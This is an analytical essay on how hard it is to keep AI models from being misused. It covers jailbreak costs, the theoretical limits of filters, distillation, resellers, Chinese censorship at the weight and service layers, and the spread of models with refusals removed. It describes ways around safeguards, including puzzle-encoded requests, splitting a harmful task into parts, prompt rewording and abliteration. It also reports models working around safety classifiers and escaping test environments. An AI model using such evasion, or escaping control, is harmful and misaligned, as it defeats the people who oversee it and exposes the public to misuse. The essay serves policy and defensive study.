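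A single bypass time for a model can also be misleading. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to help much. In a public competition to attack AI models, the models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted.

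FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to measure the cost of bypassing their safeguards. It counted a technique as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a technique that was universal in every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

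That estimate covers one set of tools and is not necessarily the lowest possible price. AISI's experts had bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release, in some rounds within hours. Even at $500 an hour, an eight-hour day of expert work would cost $4,000. OpenAI had blocked the techniques AISI reported by release. FAR.AI notes that it assumed a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

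Counting only working hours leaves out the accounts a real attacker would lose. If a provider closes an account after 50 blocked requests and finding a bypass involves 5,000 blocked requests, the attacker needs 100 accounts. AISI also thinks a novice would take far longer than its experts.

A successful universal jailbreak doesn't seem to make a model perform worse. AISI found that jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards, whereas fine-tuning away a model's refusals often reduces its quality somewhat.

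Attackers are also improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies says that over two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenses improved, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

### Holding back a release

A company that alone holds a model's weights can delay release until its safeguards are good enough. In his November 30, 2026, essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not good enough for more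 capable models.

The pause is unusually direct evidence about the limits of today's classifiers, because Anthropic gave up revenue to act on its own assessment. Outsiders can't tell from the pause how far short the classifiers fell.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had earlier reported that internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, which gave some reason for caution about internal use.

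### What filters cannot guarantee

Better engineering can make a bypass more expensive, but two theoretical results suggest that it can't make filtering perfect.

Classifiers that filter requests are usually much smaller than the model they guard, since a filter as large as the model could roughly double the computing needed for each request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power. The attacker locks a request inside a mathematical puzzle that takes a set amount of computing to open. Suppose the filter can spend one second on each request and the model ten. If the puzzle takes five seconds, the model can read the request but the filter can't. Running the filter on more machines doesn't help, because the puzzle's steps have to be done in order.

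The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which is a common but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the filter has less computing time than the model and that the model will open the puzzle and act on what it finds. Under those assumptions, there are models that no such filter can protect, because it cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues did not prove that every existing chatbot is such a model. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is intractable, again under cryptographic assumptions.

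A provider could give the filter as much computing time as the model, or refuse any request that the filter can't read. China's operators did something like the second when they blocked traffic that looked random, and they also blocked some harmless traffic. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety by themselves. AISI warns of a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a capable model understands a language that its weaker monitor doesn't.

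The second problem is that a person can divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless and combine the answers afterwards, as *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes. Extra computing power doesn't solve this. Suppose a filter catches the whole task 99 percent of the time but catches each of ten parts only 5 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, all ten parts get through about 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the whole task.

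This argument assumes that the task can be divided in this way and that the attacker knows how to divide it and combine the answers. Someone who knows this already has some of the expertise the filter is meant to withhold, so the filter may still stop a novice. The argument also assumes that the provider judges each part separately. Monitoring can connect parts sent from one account, but not easily if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models.

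Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can always decide correctly whether an output has a forbidden meaning. For this argument, they assume that the model can follow any instruction a computer program could express, including one to disguise its answer, and that the user can undo the disguise. The argument rules out a perfect filter, but a filter that is right nearly all the time could still be useful.

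### Stolen weights and copied answers

Deployment-layer controls stop working if someone steals the weights. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, a thief who copied one would have both. Anthropic's classifiers would not run on the stolen copy, so the thief would only have to remove the refusals trained into the weights.

An AI system might also copy its own weights. AISI tests models on simplified versions of the steps required, such as obtaining weights and renting computers. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent, though AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In the summer of 2026, according to CyberScoop, models from several companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. Escaping a test environment is easier than copying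 a huge file and finding computers to run it, but both require getting past a company's security.

Someone can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights through *distillation*, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training a second model to give similar ones. The second model's owner decides what safeguards it will have.

At Fable 5.2's price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus a little for the questions. The buyer could use the answers as training examples for another model, but they would provide much less than a copy of Fable 5.2 would. If the output classifier blocks answers about weapons, the examples will include few such answers. But a model trained on the examples can still gain skill at programming or scientific reasoning, which a person could later use for harm.

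*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists distillation among the subjects Fable 5 doesn't respond to. Refusing obvious requests can't stop all distillation, because a question about algebra looks the same whether a student or another AI developer sends it. The provider has to look for suspicious volume instead. A million answers from one account would stand out, but 1,000 answers from each of 1,000 accounts could look like ordinary use. The provider can close those accounts when it finds them, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected.

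### Regional blocks and resellers

AI companies also restrict service by country. A provider can check a user's IP address, phone number and payment card. A VPN or one of China's "airport" proxy services can get past the IP check. A reseller can get around the phone and card checks by opening an account in a permitted country and passing customers' requests through it.

Resellers also make monitoring and bans less effective. The provider sees one busy account and may not be able to tell which of its users sent a dangerous request. If the provider closes the account, all of those users lose access, but only until the reseller opens another. If a replacement account cost $50 and the reseller had 500 customers, each ban would cost only 10 cents per customer.

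Blocking people by nationality is harder still, because an address or a payment card doesn't prove citizenship. The American export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking Americans as well.

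### The weakest provider

An attacker who wants an ability that several models have can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Among the four models FAR.AI tested, the weakest safeguards cost $58 to bypass, regardless of how much Anthropic and OpenAI had spent on theirs. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known type with an existing defense, so the other companies could make their safeguards much stronger without a scientific breakthrough. But stricter filters irritate paying customers, and a company may lose some of them to a competitor if it is the only one to tighten its filters.

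The strongest safeguards are therefore most useful for abilities that no other model offers yet. AISI calls the time before others catch up an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare. Open models are only months behind closed ones. That might be long enough to repair the most important systems after a new type of software flaw is discovered, but it is a short time to develop a vaccine.

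## What does political censorship in Chinese models show about the two layers?

Chinese AI companies train their models to avoid certain political subjects or to repeat the government's view of them, and they enforce similar rules with filters around the chatbots they run. Many also publish their models' weights, so researchers can put the same question to a company's chatbot and to a private copy of the model. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of weight-level and deployment-layer controls.

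The rules come from 2023 regulations that require companies offering generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The companies must also restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026).

### Filters around five chatbots

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five chatbots between March 9 and 16, 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to each chatbot five times and recorded what appeared on screen and what data reached the browser.

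| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 (6%) |

All five companies are subject to the same law, but Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. These figures leave out refusals and slanted answers that came from the model itself, so Doubao may not have frankly answered the questions it didn't block.

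When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five tests. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions this way. The services filtered answers much less consistently. Of 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had their answers blocked all five times.

Part of the difference arises because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a new answer that may or may not contain a forbidden name. When asked who leads China, DeepSeek's model reliably named Xi Jinping, and the filter blocked the answer in at least four of the five tests in each language. An output filter that blocks only some answers to a question may therefore be working as its owner intended.

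The output filters also acted late. All five services sent part or all of an answer to the user's machine before blocking it. In one case Qwen's service sent a complete answer naming Xi but left only a warning on the screen. DeepSeek's and Qwen's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as the ones that got through. Some services searched the web and sent the links before blocking the question. A company could hold back every answer until a filter had checked all of it, but users would have to wait longer.

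Ablove and colleagues also tried to get past the filters by rewording the questions, partly with software, and eventually got answers to every question that an input or output filter had blocked. Like China's national filter, these filters worked much better on people who asked plainly than on people who kept trying. But the companies had no chance to respond during the test, and could have updated their filters afterwards.

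### Why companies don't rely on training

Ablove and colleagues argue that trained-in behavior is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law. A developer can't remove every forbidden idea from an enormous amount of training text. A model may produce forbidden content in reply to an innocent question, and people know many ways to get around a model's refusals. A company that fails to comply can be made to shut down its service. In July 2023, the authorities reportedly ordered two sites to stop offering generative AI because they had not met the legal requirements.

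The chatbot tests give this argument some support. When a model itself refused a question, it did so in only three of the five tests on average. Slanted answers could be just as inconsistent. When asked five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials once and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair the other four times.

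DeepSeek's filters blocked a question or an answer 230 times in 1,200 tests, while the model gave its stock refusal only 36 times. The model would probably have refused more often if the input filter had not blocked some of the most sensitive questions first.

Ablove and colleagues call their observations about the models anecdotal and infer the companies' reasons from the law and the technology. Speed is another likely reason, because a company can add a dismissed minister's name to a filter the same day, but retraining a model takes longer.

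### Censorship in R1's weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still gave censored answers when run on a private machine, without the company's filters. To their knowledge, it was the first model to do so.

In a collection of 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that none of three American models flagged as unsafe, only 2.7 percent of R1's responses were refusals. The other 97.3 percent were stock answers favorable to China. For instance, R1 answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

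This collection can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the questions it censored. For a fairer measure, they asked it 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 on 66 topics and more than 90 percent on 86 topics.

The censorship still had large gaps. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 81 percent of them in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. It also summarized and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted, without apparent censorship. Changing the prompt produced full answers to 97.86 percent of the original questions, at no cost beyond running the model.

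When run privately, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, but Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter. People who downloaded QwQ therefore avoided nearly all the refusals without changing any weights, whereas R1's censorship remained in the downloaded model.

Kimi K3, a newer model, appears to be censored at both layers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical requests. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests outright, which explains at most 27.5 points of the gap. The remaining points, at least 36, must come from the model or from a less visible part of the service.

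### Retraining R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then gathered 40,000 prompts about them, prepared factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

In Perplexity's test of 1,000 prompts, the original R1 censored its answers to about 85 percent and R1 1776 censored none. The test looked for evasive and overly sanitized answers as well as refusals, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights. Scores on four language and math tests barely changed, with the largest change on a math competition, from 80.96 to 79.8 percent. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found none of R1's usual forms of censorship.

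The new answers were not always accurate, however. Naseh and colleagues had two AI judges compare R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with answers the researchers had got from the original R1 by changing the prompt. One judge found the original more accurate 58 percent of the time and the other 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The judges had to pick a winner each time, so these figures don't measure how many answers contained mistakes.

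Some of the censorship also came back. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. After compression to 8 bits per weight, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, it refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed version but was serving customers the compressed one.

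Perplexity's retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without erasing them, much as refusal training suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Perplexity had fixed its own service by April 8, 2025, but anyone who had downloaded and compressed the weights would have had to notice and fix the problem themselves.

### An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in July, reports on an experiment by CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work on Hacker News as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT used distillation to improve OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at finance, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher, and then checked whether the American model had picked up the teacher's censorship. The Semafor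 headline is misleading, because CTGT did not remove anything from a Chinese model's weights.

The check used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of question differed by about 45 points. For every model CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's output, the difference stayed within one point of its value before that training.

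This outcome was likely because the training material was about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. Models can pass on traits through unrelated data, but mainly when teacher and student are the same model, according to a Nature Asia summary of the research. CTGT plans to try a Chinese model as the student next.

Censorship does transfer when the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its math and science scores hardly changed. Adding this kind of control can therefore take as little effort as removing it, and a company that distills a Chinese model could add it by accident.

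### Refusals and slanted answers

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls refusals "hard censorship" and the omission of critical facts "soft censorship". Hard censorship is easy to test for because a program can recognize a stock refusal. A tester can recognize a slanted answer only by knowing what is false or missing. A test that counted only refusals would have missed 97 percent of the censorship in Naseh and colleagues' collection.

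Counting only refusals could also get a trend backwards. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. It scored 21,708 responses separately for refusals and for framing that advanced the Chinese government's account, such as describing detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centers. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell and slanted framing rose.

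Alibaba may not have chosen to replace one with the other. The four models differ somewhat in size, and the newest has a different design. Two AI judges scored the responses, but they agreed with the majority of three human experts on 89 percent of a sample of 200.

Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of slanted framing in every model, including the two from outside China, so some of the slant probably comes from the Chinese text that models learn from. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that training on state-censored text makes a model's output more likely to align with the state.

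If that is the source, slant may be harder to remove than refusals, because correcting it requires finding each affected subject and supplying a better account. Perplexity did this for about 300 topics that experts knew China censors. Its test also concentrated on frequently censored topics, so it can't rule out slant on subjects that nobody thought to list.

### How fair is the comparison?

The two layers don't enforce exactly the same rules. The law holds companies responsible for the services they run, so they have a strong reason to make their filters strict and less reason to make censorship in published weights hard to remove. R1 may therefore be a poor guide to how durable a weight-level control could be if its developer tried to make it last.

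The studies also used different models. Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek's chatbot with V3, while Naseh and colleagues mainly studied R1. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 questions from their R1 study, it censored 13 percent of them. In Perplexity's test, V3 censored about 73 percent. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of censorship.

Versions of a model with the same name can behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. Amazon may have changed the model or its settings, so a test through another company's service isn't always a reliable test of the published weights.

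R1 1776 is also weak evidence that removal is cheap. Naseh and colleagues say retraining a model of roughly 700 billion weights costs more than academic researchers can afford. Perplexity could pay for it and work openly with facts that are easy to find outside China. Someone trying to restore a model's missing knowledge of weapons would have neither advantage. But once someone has retrained a model and released its weights, others can download it for free.

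### People who use a model as it comes

Most people will never retrain a model or look for a version someone else has retrained. They get both layers of censorship if they use the developer's chatbot, but using the same model through another company usually removes the developer's filters and leaves whatever censorship is in the weights. They may not know whose model it is. The American company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

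R1 1776 helps only people who know about it and choose it. Its download page once showed 57,030 downloads in the previous month. A single download can serve many people, but Ablove and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million chatbot users in mainland China alone.

A refusal shows users that something is missing and may prompt them to look elsewhere, like the block page in the experiment Roberts described. Yang and colleagues argue that a fluent, slanted answer removes this signal. A weight-level control can therefore affect nearly everyone who uses the original model, even if a company like Perplexity can easily remove it.

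Each new model also has its own controls, so someone who switched from R1 1776 to DeepSeek V4 Flash would face censorship again unless somebody retrained the new model too. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims and only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China.

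## Which lessons from network filtering apply to open weights?

The history of network filtering is a good guide to how quickly a bypass spreads and how many people never bother to use one. It is a poorer guide to what companies and governments can do about open weights, because a downloaded model, unlike a VPN, doesn't need an ongoing connection. The lesson about repairing controls after a bypass is mostly discouraging, since a developer can't update the copies that other people hold.

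### How modified models spread

In 2007, Schneier feared that one teenager would package a way past Australia's porn filter for all the others. Much the same now happens with open-weight models. People remove a model's refusals and post the modified version, usually on Hugging Face, the main public hub for sharing AI models.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the hub for labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories as of September 9, 2025, most of them holding a single model. They had at least 43.1 million downloads. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models, which complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19.2 percent for a group of unmodified models.

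Counts from 2026 are lower because they use narrower labels. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 in July under three common labels. Sokhansanj's search also included "roleplay", which can describe a model whose safeguards have not been removed.

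*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a higher total of 11,598, partly because it included models that never had safeguards to break. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of them between January 2024 and early March 2026, with most of the copies prepared by other people to run on ordinary computers. About 1,800 copies of one account's 192 models appeared on other accounts.

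Until late 2025, making an original required an understanding of a language model's internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. These totals are uncertain because an AI model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its work by hand, but sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain such a sudden rise.

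Removing safeguards can cost more for the most powerful open models, but once someone shares a stripped copy, others can get it for almost nothing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, cites tests by Anthropic and puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, at about $1,200. By early October 2026, someone had posted a stripped version on Hugging Face.

However, a large supply of modified models doesn't prove that many people use them. The 43.1 million downloads are spread across thousands of modified models, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because someone who rents a new server each week may download the same model each time.

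10a Labs also counted software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used modified models. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before the one-command tool and coincided with the spread of Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install. Use seems to depend more on how easily people can install a model than on how many modified models exist. About a quarter of the 1,643 projects were openly malicious, and the rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

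### Who does friction stop?

Roberts found that small obstacles stop most people in China from getting around the filter, and most people who use open models also seem to use them unmodified. Sokhansanj found that modified models made up only about 0.4 percent of the models on Hugging Face. In October 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, listed 529 models, one of which was uncensored.

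Friction is therefore a reasonable defense for ordinary products. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries has no reason to look for a model with its refusals removed, so the developer's refusals stay in place for the shop's customers. A customer who makes a harmful request out of anger or curiosity may give up when the chatbot refuses.

The obstacles are getting smaller, though. Some companies now run modified models for their customers, who don't have to install anything. 10a Labs reports that one of them, Venice.ai, commissioned a modified model from a well-known producer and charges as little as 20 cents per million input tokens for uncensored text. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that another company introduced a cheaper version of its service in October. Others have connected modified models to Telegram,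 where using one is as easy as sending a message.

Friction is much less useful against harm that a few determined people could cause. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 10 of them are persistent enough to attempt something catastrophic. If friction stops 900 of the others and none of the 10, it would greatly reduce fraud and harassment but hardly change the risk of a catastrophe.

The argument that friction stops novices, who are said to gain most from a model's help and to be easily discouraged, was stronger when removing refusals took skill. Models with their refusals removed can now be downloaded or rented, so friction mainly deters people who aren't willing to go to some trouble. Attempting to make a biological weapon would take far more trouble than installing a program, so anyone serious about it would probably get past this obstacle, whether or not they were an expert.

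Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering models without safeguards to everyone on a public site. Taking those models off the site would make them somewhat harder for everyone else to get.

### Hubs, hosts and payment companies

Governments that could not recognize circumvention traffic often turned to app stores and cloud companies. Model hubs look like a natural equivalent for open weights, especially because three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. Removing a few accounts would affect far more of the supply than pursuing more than a thousand producers one at a time.

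Hugging Face has used this power unevenly. Its content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. A clause in a May 2026 version of the policy also lets the company moderate other kinds of content as AI develops. But Lin and colleagues found that it acted against uncensored models only when users reported them.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3 there, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the models differently. A possible reason is that its policy forbids models designed for attacks, and a model that answers everything was not necessarily designed for them.

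The company's treatment of image and voice models has been uneven too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company kept similar models of Joe Biden. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the hub produced fake nudes without anyone trying to bypass a safeguard, according to *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, which the hub's policy forbids.

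Payment companies have had a larger effect on at least one hub. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000. It had announced the ban in advance, and users organized to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how these users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under meaningless names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them.

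About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one other site. The ban still made the rest harder to find, and some may have disappeared for good. But users chose which models to save, so they probably saved the ones people wanted most.

Stripped language models also outlast the accounts that post them. An account with 936 of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' collection has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

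A circumvention tool depends on other companies for as long as people use it, as Signal and Telegram found when Google and Amazon ended domain fronting. But a model downloaded to a laptop keeps working after the hosting site deletes its page. Companies keep more influence over the largest models, which may need rented computers to run, though a company that rents out computers may not know what its customers run on them.

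Tighter control by these companies would also affect people who need a model that doesn't refuse. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that the company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work, and then used an open model. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but security teams have to handle malicious code to investigate an attack. Identity checks, like those Anthropic uses for Mythos, could solve the problem for a hosted model, but arranging them during an emergency might take too long.

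### What does the law require?

American federal law puts few limits on open weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, explains that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. One law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Private companies and individuals can still download the same models, and Sharma thinks a ban on downloading them might not be lawful.

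In September 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering two stronger measures: putting Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, on a trade blacklist, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 technology companies and other organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Liability would give hosts a strong reason to drop a model, but it would depend on which country the model came from rather than on whether its safeguards worked.

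The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates the developer more directly. It exempts many open-source models from some documentation rules, but developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights. This duty is most useful before publication, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it.

China may restrict what its developers publish. Sharma reported in September that the government was considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. In October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Even a government as powerful as China's has little to gain from restricting exports of weights that people abroad already have.

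Developers can also set conditions in a license. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and a developer could use a similar clause to make hosts keep certain safeguards. Large companies would probably comply, because they are easy to find and sue, but many smaller operators might not. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5 percent of the uncensored open models behind the web applications they studied were being used in breach of their licenses.

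### Repair before and after release

China's filter has lasted because its operators can change it whenever a circumvention tool gets through. The developer of an open model can make such changes only before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use a hosted version and fix problems before releasing the weights.

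Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights would get the safety training but not the screening or monitoring systems.

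The training did not hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its description of the safeguards as not "meaningful" should be read with some caution. A delay helps only if the developer uses it to strengthen the safeguards in the weights.

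After releasing a model, a developer can publish a safer successor and hope that people switch. Switching is plausible because AI models age quickly and users like new ones. The people who modify models also follow new releases. Qwen's share of the modified repositories in Sokhansanj's main families rose from 16.6 percent before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterwards.

The old model doesn't get worse when a better one appears, though. If it could write convincing scam messages in 2024, it still can. People who want the best available model may switch to the successor, but someone who needs only a particular dangerous ability can keep using the old one. The successor may even increase the danger if it is more capable and its refusals are just as easy to remove.

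Defenders can sometimes fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave trusted defenders access before the public, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about five months to fix them before anyone, including attackers, could use GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking abilities, without the developer's supervision.

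This kind of repair can also be disruptive. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. Wright reports that sites around the world went offline while their owners installed the fix.

### Borders and police

The comparison between filters and open weights is weakest where a filter depends on state power. China can detain someone for having a circumvention app, and it controls the few cables that connect the country to the outside world. A model's developer can close a customer's account or sue over a license, but it can't search people's computers.

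A state can restrict access to open weights within its borders. China has used its network filter to block Hugging Face, and Sokhansanj notes that the government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. These measures probably make modified models harder to get in China, but they don't stop people abroad from modifying Chinese models, which were the starting point for 38 percent of the modified repositories that 10a Labs found.

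A network filter is also less effective against a model than against a news site, because a reader has to get past the filter each time they want new articles, while a model has to get through only once. If a filter stops 97 percent of attempts to download a model and each attempt is independent, a person who keeps trying has about an even chance of getting it within 23 attempts. They can then share it with other people inside the country without having to get past the filter again.

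### Knowledge that isn't in the model

Pretraining data filtering has no close equivalent on a network. A page blocked in China still exists on a server in another country, and a VPN user can get the whole page at once. Removing the refusals from a model trained on filtered data doesn't give it the knowledge that was filtered out. The history of network filtering therefore makes this kind of control look less durable than it is, at least until someone shares a retrained model.

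However, filtering may not suit every dangerous subject. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, which is tied to defensive security. A model that never learned how software fails would be bad at programming. GLM-5.3 has caused the most concern over hacking, and developers may not be able to filter that subject out without making their models much less useful.

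### When one developer declines

China's filter can block a foreign website without the owner's cooperation, but a weight-level control covers only the models of developers who adopt it. Suppose ten developers publish equally capable models, and nine raise the cost of removing a safeguard to $1 million. If removing the tenth model's safeguard costs $1,200, an attacker can choose that one and pay far less than the average of about $900,000.

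The same problem exists among hosted models, but a company with weak safeguards can strengthen them later. When a developer publishes weights, the weakest version stays available. Other developers can then protect only the abilities that the published model lacks.

GLM-5.3 shows how small that difference can be. Vonk summarizes a test in which Anthropic asked models to build a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, which kept that level of ability from most attackers for a few months, until another company published a model that nearly matched it.

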